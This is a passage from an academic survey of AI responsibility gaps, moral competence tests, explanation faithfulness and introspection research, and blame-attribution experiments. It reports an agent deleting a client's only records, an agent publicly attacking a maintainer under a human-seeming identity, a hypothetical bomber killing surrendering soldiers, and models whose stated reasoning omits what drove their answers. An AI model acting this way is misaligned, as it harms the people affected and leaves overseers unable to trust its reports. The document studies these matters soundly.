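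One of his examples is lifts in an office tower that learn where people tend to wait. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, and they should stop doing so when it ends. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them, so it couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay.

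The storage agent doesn't quite fit this account, because its weights stay fixed while it works. So the developer could test the same model that the company uses. But the developer couldn't test it on every possible set of folders and instructions, and nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete this particular folder.

Matthias points out that having nobody to blame isn't always a problem. He gives the example of a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, where a signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common in everyday life, where people expect to find someone responsible.

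### A bomber that chooses its target

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers are surrendering, and it has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an autonomous aircraft does it.

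The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets. Sparrow adds that once a system learns for itself, its programmers no longer control its choices. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't choose the target. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully but too young to be responsible for what he does.

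Matthias and Sparrow draw different practical conclusions from similar premises. Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for killing them. He allows for the occasional accident, but says it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

His comparison with child soldiers may undermine his argument. If a commander gives a twelve-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, the commander is surely to blame for the deaths that follow. One reason not to send the boy is that he will make his own decisions once he gets there.

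### Answering for the decision to use it

The commander's case suggests a reason to deny premise 2. The person who deploys an unpredictable system decides whether it runs and can foresee roughly what might go wrong, even if she doesn't control what it does.

Sparrow accepts this reply for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and he is responsible if they do. But Sparrow says that a weapon that chooses its own targets is different. If autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less accurate, but armies want them because they expect them to be more accurate. He argues that the more of the decision the machine makes, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

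Choosing a target is different from missing one, but it is unclear why a choice by something that isn't a moral agent should protect the officer from blame. If an adult soldier commits a massacre against orders, the officer can at least blame the soldier. He can't blame the aircraft if premise 3 is true. Sparrow's argument requires the machine to be enough like a person that the decision is no longer the officer's, but not so much like a person that the machine is responsible for it.

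In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that we can settle who is responsible by looking at the whole military chain of command. On this approach, one officer might answer for the weapon's rules of engagement and another for sending it to a place full of civilians, though neither picked the target.

The reply also depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm. The lift manufacturer couldn't have known that this executive would get stuck on this floor, but it knew that its lifts learn by making mistakes and would sooner or later leave somebody waiting. Matthias sets this kind of knowledge aside in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a lift won't make errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

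That seems hasty. We blame someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit, even though she can't predict which child will step into the road, because she knew that one might. Responsibility depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but that there may have been no safer system to choose.

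### Too many people to blame

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves an *abundance* of responsibility rather than a gap, with many people responsible for the same harm. This contradicts the argument's conclusion, so anyone who accepts it must reject at least one premise. Premise 2 is again the easiest to reject, since it has to be true of everyone involved, and a large project gives many people some control over the result.

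In the case of the deleted records, the people who might answer for the loss include the employee, the manager who let the agent delete files, whoever decided against a backup, the engineers who trained the model, and the people at the developer who decided how often the model should stop to ask questions. Each of them could have made the loss less likely.

It is harder to say how much blame each person deserves, and Kiener agrees that AI poses a serious challenge for responsibility. If a client writes to five people, each may reply that the main fault lies elsewhere. Still, it makes a practical difference whether we describe this as an abundance of responsibility or a gap. A gap would give the client no reason to keep looking for someone responsible, whereas an abundance would have to be divided, as courts and insurers do after any accident with several causes.

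### Agreeing to answer in advance

Another reply is to deny premise 1, at least if we extend it from blame to every way of holding someone responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person could agree beforehand to answer for what a machine does, even if this agreement is their only connection to its actions. The person would accept this risk as a condition of holding a prestigious office. A general might promise to resign, or to face punishment, if an autonomous weapon killed civilians.

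The general's promise to take the blame would give the victims' families somebody to question. It might also make him more careful about approving the weapon, in which case he would have some control over the outcome. But if he had none, his promise wouldn't make him guilty. People can give permission just by saying so, but they can't take on blame that way. If I offer to take the blame for a theft you committed, you are still guilty of it.

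So the proposal works better for accountability than for moral responsibility, because a person can be accountable without having done anything wrong. The law can impose similar accountability without anyone volunteering. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for parties well placed to prevent a harm, meaning those parties would have to pay for it without proof that they were at fault.

Companies could also use such an office to create a scapegoat. If a bank paid a junior manager a small bonus to answer for its trading software but gave her no power to switch it off, the arrangement would mostly protect the people above her.

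### Someone who has to explain

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, considers the problem from the perspective of the person harmed. He sets aside his earlier suggestion of holding machines "virtually" responsible and assumes that only humans can be responsible. Like Aristotle, he treats control and knowledge as conditions of responsibility, and he accepts that AI makes both hard to satisfy. He adds that there are often "many things" involved as well as many hands. In an aircraft, for example, a faulty sensor may feed bad data to software that works as designed, and investigators then have to find out who was in charge of each part and of the connection between them.

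He rejects the step from "no one had full control" to "no one owes an answer", though he denies none of the three premises outright. People affected by a decision can reasonably ask why it was made, and those who develop or use the AI owe them reasons. A banker who refuses someone a loan because the software recommended it, and can't say why, has let down the applicant as well as failing to understand her own tools. The software's own explanation is useful only if it helps the banker give a better answer.

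Coeckelbergh doesn't ask for a complete list of causes, which we don't expect from anyone else. A person who knows what the applicant needs to understand can choose the relevant ones. But he thinks society should consider whether to allow automation at all where decisions are made too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in some financial trading and missile defence.

This changes how we should judge a user's ignorance of what the system will do, which Premise 2 treats as an excuse. Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using, and Coeckelbergh suggests that relying on an instrument one doesn't understand may be a way of offloading responsibility. The employee who typed the request to the storage agent could plead ignorance more easily than the company that chose the agent.

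### Gaps that people make

Some apparent gaps exist because people have made it hard to see who had control. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias himself now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, as well as the rich, "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, before most software learned anything. Cooper and colleagues bring them up to date.

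| Barrier | In 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams and companies write parts of one system. | Companies also build on each other's datasets and trained models. |
| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software. | Some error really is unavoidable in a statistical system. |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and look no further. | People call the machine intelligent, or blame chance. |
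| Ownership without liability | Companies claim strong property rights but disclaim liability for harm. | Companies cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. |

Blaming the computer is tempting because computers now do work that people in responsible positions used to do. When a loan or a diagnosis goes wrong, we find a machine where we would once have found the person to blame. Nissenbaum thought this was like blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet caused the wound, but it had no intentions. Once we have one explanation, we tend to stop looking for others.

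Cooper and colleagues describe a more technical version. Suppose a system for detecting tumours is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. When it misses a tumour, they can say that it is performing as expected. But people chose to release a system that would be wrong 6% of the time, and they can be asked why. If pointing to the error rate fails as an excuse, the developers can call the missed tumour a bug, and if nobody accepts that, they can go back to the error rate.

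The barriers make premise 2 look more convincing than it is, because people can easily mistake failing to find the person who had control for discovering that nobody had any. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through all these people as a technical problem that can be worked on. They also note that many computer scientists demanded that developers fix discrimination by algorithms, though they could have dismissed it as a bug.

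### Laundering, crumple zones and sinks

A university department's chair wants to abolish the teaching of phlogiston, an obsolete theory of fire, but would rather not face the phlogiston experts. So the chair hands the decision to a committee whose members all want to abolish it too, and later tells the experts that it was the committee's decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, use this example to explain *agency laundering*. On their definition, a party launders its agency when five things are true:

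1. It is morally responsible for some area.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a committee or a program, helps to cause what happens there.
3. It credits that thing with a relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, it obscures how far its own actions caused the outcome.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for things that it is responsible for.

A company can use software to make decisions without laundering its agency, provided it explains its own part openly. Rubel, Castro and Pham apply the definition to another of Matthias's examples, a robotic pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. If the manufacturer sold the toy without testing for this risk, and then said that no one could have anticipated the injury because machine learning is too opaque, it would be using the responsibility gap to launder its agency. They leave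 open whether there are also genuine gaps.

People can also be blamed for failures they could do very little to prevent. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is an operator who has to take over from a self-driving car with a second's warning. Officially, a human was in charge, so there is no gap. But if we accept premise 1, it isn't fair to blame her, and the people who gave her an impossible job may escape attention. Rubel, Castro and Pham point out that a company can launder its agency through her as it can through a machine.

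Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, define an *ethics sink* roughly as a responsibility gap that people don't notice because they wrongly credit something with moral agency. Suppose a welfare office's AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits. The office announces that it has "held the system accountable" by shutting it down, and the family's complaint goes no further. In Schmitz and Bryson's view, shutting down the system no more holds it responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. They don't think Floridi and Sanders's theory implies that it does, but they warn that people could misapply the theory by mistaking such measures for punishment.

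Schmitz and Bryson also deny that AI has to produce ethics sinks. An official often doesn't need to understand a model's weights to check its work. If a model lists where two documents disagree, she can read both and see whether the list is right. This is a reply to Matthias, who argues that because nobody can read a neural network, nobody controls what it does. The check works only if the office gives her the time and records to do it, which Schmitz and Bryson regard as a design decision. They add that the myth of unaccountable AI can be self-fulfilling, because a government that believes it may not bother to buy a system that keeps proper records.

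The definitions describe what to look for, but experiments are needed to test whether an AI system or an overseer draws blame away from the others.

### When no amount of effort would help

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think talk of barriers is too optimistic because it suggests that we could always remove them. They call a situation *constitutively unaccountable* if its mix of people, systems and institutions leaves nobody who can explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. The arrangement itself would then have to change, because no effort within it would help. Their framework, presented at a conference in October 2026, draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. It contains 20 conditions, each with a question an auditor could ask.

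Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to a case involving OpenClaw, software for AI agents with persistent memory. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

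The total is less alarming than it sounds. Some of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person or can experience consequences. The answer would also be no for a spam filter, and nobody thinks spam filters are beyond accountability. Nguyen and colleagues also say they may have found so many conditions partly because they chose such an autonomous system.

They place the conditions on a scale. Some need only existing measures, such as naming a person in charge. Others need new rules, which powerful companies may resist. At the far end, accountability is impossible because the candidate lacks the necessary capacities, and their example is an AI system that can't feel remorse or punishment. But this repeats premise 3, which shows that the agent can't answer for the attack but leaves open whether its operator can. The operator's anonymity is an old problem that also arises in hit-and-run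 accidents.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap is new. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, say that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap turns into one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agency we think AI has. Either it is a case of many hands, or we have to accept that a group can be responsible as a whole.

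Nguyen and colleagues identify some conditions that were rare in 1996. An agent can start other agents, which can start more, so the list of those involved grows faster than anyone can trace it. The OpenClaw agent's human-seeming identity came from the software's default settings, so its operator did not have to plan a disguise. Both conditions widen the existing accountability gap, but requiring operators to register their agents would narrow it.

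### The deleted records, step by step

The lost client files are a poor example of a responsibility gap. Even if we grant that blame requires control and foresight, and that the storage agent isn't a moral agent, the case leaves a gap only if Premise 2 is true of everyone else.

Premise 2 may be true of the employee, if nobody told her that the agent could reach client files, but it isn't true of whoever gave the agent permission to delete them. That person couldn't have predicted which folder the agent would pick, but they controlled the permission and could easily have foreseen that a program told to free up space might delete something important. Whoever left the company without a backup could have foreseen losing files even without AI, because disks fail. The developer may have known from its tests that the agent sometimes deletes files without checking. The argument therefore fails at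 premise 2, because several people have something to answer for.

We can rescue the argument by supposing that everyone was more careful. The developer tested the agent thoroughly, and the company gave it access only to temporary files and kept a backup in another building. An unknown flaw in the operating system lets one of the agent's commands reach the client's records, and the same night a flood destroys the backup. Nobody had the relevant control or foresight. A different theory of responsibility might not find anyone responsible either. Some theories base responsibility on whether an act reflects badly on someone's character, judgement or regard for others, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) notes that an accident with a self-driving car might not reflect badly on anyone.

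This version of the case resembles the vehicle lost on Mars. If an ordinary clean-up program had deleted the records through the same flaw, we would call it bad luck. It seems like more than that here mainly because the agent picked the folder and then apologized, which makes it look like a culprit.

The client would still have a claim to an explanation, and the company could still have to pay under a contract or a rule of strict liability. The company would also have to show her the tests, the restrictions and the backup before it could fairly tell her that no one was to blame.

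## Tests of moral competence and self-explanation in language models

If the company has to explain to the client how it lost her records, it might start by asking the storage agent. The agent has already written that it should have checked before deleting anything. That remark is useful if the agent can recognise a moral reason and accurately report what led it to act. Researchers have tested language models for both abilities, but mostly with short written questions rather than with agents at work, so the results are only indirect evidence about the storage agent.

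### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

A model can answer a moral question correctly without relying on the considerations that make the answer correct. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

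Two agents might both decline to delete a folder, one because the folder holds the only copy of somebody's records, and the other because the folder's name contains the word "client", which often appeared with warnings in its training data. They perform equally well, but the second agent would delete the only copy if the folder were named "misc".

UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where Haas's co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, explains why ordinary tests can't tell two such systems apart. Models have been trained on the well-known moral test questions and commentary on them, so a good test needs questions that aren't in their training data. Some models also gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick an option or reply briefly in their own words. A test therefore has to vary both details that matter morally and details that don't.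 For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

Earlier tests mostly measured performance. In 2024, for example, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a "modified moral Turing test" to study how people respond to a machine's moral judgements. A good imitation of moral reasoning would also pass such a test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

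Competence in Haas's sense is close to reasons-responsiveness, and a system could have it without feeling anything. A model that passed a good test of this competence would therefore have much of what the functional view requires. Véliz could still object that the model did not understand what it was saying.

### Listing what matters in a dilemma

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers listed the criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and another language model checks whether an answer meets them. Even strong models scored only about 60–75%.

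Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists and the models wrote essays. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of what was in the philosophers' checklists, whereas its essays had scored 71%. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average essay score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

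I would put more weight on the first result than on the second, one might say, but even the first has a problem.

LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86% of the philosophers' content, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its essays scored only 54%. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models have the moral knowledge too. The result could also mean that writing checklists is too easy to separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Rewriting the criteria is another weakness, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet, and GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, was one of the models being scored. Nobody gave the essay task to humans, so it is unclear what a good human score would be.

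Still, the checklists are decent evidence that models can identify which considerations bear on a choice, which is part of what List requires of a responsible agent. The storage agent would probably have listed "the files may be irreplaceable" if asked for a checklist, but it had to identify this risk unprompted, in the middle of a clean-up. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good checklists and fail in messier settings, and that their results don't show whether models make their judgments for the right reasons.

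*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) comes a little closer to the agent's situation by adding morally irrelevant noise to the cases. Across eight models, the noise changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but had much less effect on their content. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues' less reassuring finding that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the case is fairly clear. Both results could be true if the noise affects how models weigh considerations more than which ones they notice. That would be a serious failing on both the functional and standard views, since an agent has to act on its reasons and not just list them.

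### Whether the weighing is consistent

Suppose a model judges that losing a client's records is worse than breaking a promise, that breaking a promise is worse than disobeying a manager, and that disobeying a manager is worse than losing the records. Each judgement might sound sensible, but no scale of wrongness fits all three. They violate *transitivity*. If $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ is at least as wrong as $y$, transitivity requires that

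$$x \succeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succeq z \ \Rightarrow \ x \succeq z$$

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices satisfy this condition. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices.

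In 36 of the 60 sets, the options that the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. If a coin toss had settled each of the 21 pairs that seven principles make, only about one set in 400 would have done so. But the preferences were often weak. Only eight sets still fitted a ranking when Wasson and colleagues required the model to favour the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 90%.

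The order of presentation affected the rankings more than it should. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which description came first changed the ranking or whether there was one at all. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, averaging hid these changes. Four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them, but the pooled rankings matched none of the individual sets.

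The position of a sentence isn't a moral reason, so these failures count against the models on any theory that requires them to respond to reasons. They aren't decisive, because people show order effects in moral choices too. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas current agents usually reason before they answer. GPT-5.2 did much better than the others on the stricter 90% test, passing it in six of its 12 sets, while no other model passed it in more than one. Passing would have shown less than failing does, because a model that ranked the descriptions by length would also be perfectly consistent.

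### The same verdict with different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how two groups of people and five models rated the character and motives of a doctor who discovers that colleagues are billing fraudulently. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much the average rating, on a six-point scale, changed when he reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human ratings come from the smaller group, which had 125 people.

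| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor more favorably for speaking up. But people also suspected him of wanting to hurt a colleague and didn't think he was more altruistic, while the models rated him as more altruistic. People who thought he was hostile tended to rate his character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

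The models may have been right that the doctor wanted to help, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. But the study undermines the inference from agreement to competence, since a model can reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives. The weaker link between hostility and character in the models' ratings is more worrying, because malice is normally relevant to what we think of someone. However, the ratings came from a single scenario, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already two years old. A newer model might match people on every measure. That would satisfy a functional theorist more than Himma, who would ask whether anything in the model amounted to disapproving of malice.

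### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

The client needs to know why the agent deleted her folder, not how it would assess whistleblowers. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable and *faithful* if it reflects what actually drove the decision. Only a faithful explanation makes the agent answerable in any useful sense.

Early tests of faithfulness put a hint about the answer in the question and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported such tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them only a minority of the time. Hints influence newer models less often, which makes the tests less informative, because they can only measure disclosure when a hint has affected the answer.

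Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore designed a test that doesn't depend on tricking anyone. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. With medical data, the test works like this:

1. A model reads a description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
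3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the first model's answer and the second patient. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model gives its answer about the second patient, and the researchers see which predictions were right.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, then

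$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Self-explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. The explanations are therefore informative, and a model that gives them is answerable to some extent in the functional sense. But the gain varied widely by subject, from 43% for diagnosing diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. The smallest gain was thus on the kind of question where people are most likely to demand an explanation.

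Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the researchers' predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, but under its stated principle it would have gone straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

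If a person behaved like this, we might suspect that he had hidden his real reason or didn't know it. With a model, chance is another possibility, since its answers vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to faithfulness tests that rely on single runs, and says that asking for an explanation can affect a model's answer. Mayne and colleagues reran two of their models many times and estimated that chance accounted for less than half of the shortfall. Even if chance explained the car that swerved, the model's principle wouldn't have been guiding its choices, which is a problem for the functional view too.

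### Explaining oneself better than an onlooker could

An explanation can be useful without coming from self-knowledge. An experienced doctor could often guess why a colleague made a diagnosis, and the guess might help us predict the colleague's next diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues tested how much models know about themselves in particular by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

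Models' own explanations did better than an outsider's in every family, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's. An outsider with no access to the model's workings could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. If the storage agent is like these models, another capable model would have guessed most of what the agent could tell the client about the deletion.

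People may not be much better at explaining their own choices. The survey of agentic models cites experiments from the 1970s in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. If accountability required perfect self-knowledge, no human would be accountable for anything. But a person can usually be held to the reason she gave, even if she made it up afterwards, because she remembers giving it and others will remind her.

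More capable models may explain their own decisions better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models did this more successfully. But prompting could make the explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful, and one type of prompt made the edits more human-like but less faithful. A company that instructs its agent to give explanations that satisfy clients might therefore get less accurate ones.

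Training can also improve self-explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same workings. This is self-explanation in a slightly loose sense, because the training changes the model that does the explaining. The finding suggests that the kind of answerability the functional view requires is partly an engineering problem. On Fenoglio's view, an accurate report would still not be a commitment, however much of this training the model received.

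### Reports about internal states

The storage agent also wrote that it was deeply sorry, a claim about its state rather than its reasons. Such claims can be unstable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own states shifted when a situation was framed differently, even though their functional state stayed the same.

To test a model's self-reports, researchers need to know what is happening inside it, and the easiest way is to insert something known. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic by altering *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To isolate the concept of capital letters, for instance, he recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt. He then told a model that "thoughts" might be injected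 into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey stresses that the models still failed most of the time, and that they may have invented the details they added about their experience.

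Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models might only be noticing that something was odd. They added a condition in which they did not manipulate the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected injections at least as well as Lindsey's Claude models, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. It couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart even when the researchers offered both as options. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because they had no access to them.

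A simpler task gives a higher success rate but may show even less. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a basic statistical classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and a classifier beat chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so detecting it doesn't show that the model knows how its own processing works.

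Other results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models' reports causally depend on the internal states they describe, and that models process this information before answering. *Latent Introspection* found that a Qwen model denied injections in its answers although its activations contained clear signs of detecting them. Giving it accurate information about how introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. A model's denials may therefore be as unreliable as its positive reports.

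In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of research on introspection in language models and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection. Only their developers can examine the most promising models, so he thinks it is up to those companies to show that their models are different.

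Passing every one of these tests would show only that a model can detect a planted concept, not that it knows why it deleted a folder. Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to accountability. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said that it had meant to write the word.

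The model seems to check some record of its earlier state to decide whether an output was intentional. An agent that did this reliably could distinguish its own mistakes from someone else's tampering. But Lindsey had inserted the word both times, so the model had taken responsibility for something it didn't do. The employee should therefore still check the command log if the storage agent admits to deleting the folder.

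## Experiments on when people blame an AI system

Even if the client knows from the command log that the storage agent deleted the folder, she still has to decide whom to blame. Most philosophers would tell her not to blame the agent, but she may blame it anyway and then press the company less hard for an answer. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

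Psychologists study such reactions by asking people to read a short story, or *vignette*, in which an AI system causes harm, and to rate how much each party is to blame. They then vary a detail of the story and see whether the ratings change. Some experiments vary how human-like the system seems, and others vary how independently it acts. These features often go together in real products, but they call for different remedies. A company can remove an agent's name and chatty manner without affecting its work, but requiring the agent to ask permission for every step would make it much less useful.

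### A hobby and a favourite film

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories adapted from real incidents. In one, a photo-organising AI called Mia labels a man's African American friends as "gorillas". In the first of three studies, 180 people read three stories each, rated the AI's mental capacities on a seven-point scale, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

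On average, people assigned 8% of the blame to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the blame, about four percentage points for each point on the scale, and gave the company about three points less. But people who already wanted to blame the AI might have credited it with a mind for that reason, so this study can't show which came first.

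In the second study, 163 participants read about an AI system that put some of a university's medical workers ahead of others for COVID-19 vaccines, or censored important news. Some of them also read a profile that described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking, had a dog, and loved Star Wars. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The profile raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating went from 5.6 to 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

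A fondness for hiking has nothing to do with distributing vaccines, so this is fairly good evidence that seeming human is enough to attract some blame. But participants who read the profile also thought the AI was better at planning and making decisions, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of human-likeness.

In the third study, 101 people read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions, so the description mixed personality with independence. Participants again divided 100% of the blame. They assigned 10% to Tony and 6% to the nameless AI, while the company's share was 23% with Tony and 29% without him. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and that was because Joo used one-tailed tests, which cover only differences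 in the predicted direction and so require weaker evidence. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Across the three studies, the AI's blame rose consistently with its perceived mind, but the company's blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. In that format, participants who thought Tony and the company were both more at fault could not raise both shares without lowering someone else's. The extra points for Tony could have come from the programmer or the government instead of the company, but they had to come from someone, so the company's smaller share is weak evidence that participants thought it was less at fault.

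### A correlation of −0.68

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger shift of blame. In the first study, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less human-like language. People trusted the more human-like version more on every measure, and its apparent sensitivity to their emotions explained the effect on how they behaved towards it. In the second study, 430 people read six descriptions of good and bad things done by an AI home assistant, which was presented as very human-like, slightly human-like or not human-like at all. Participants blamed the assistant more when it was presented as human-like. Those who held the AI more responsible also held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

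What that correlation shows depends on how participants gave their ratings. If they divided a fixed total among $k$ parties, and the ratings of all the parties varied equally, the average correlation between two parties would have to be

$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

That is −1 for two parties, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four. A fixed total could therefore produce a figure like −0.68 by arithmetic alone. In Joo's first study, which had a fixed total and four parties, the correlation between the AI's share and the company's was −0.44. Correlations can be much weaker when people rate each party separately. In *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), participants gave separate blame ratings to a military robot, its operator and the commanding officer. Blame for the robot correlated at only −0.16 with blame for the officer, and at almost exactly zero with blame for the operator.

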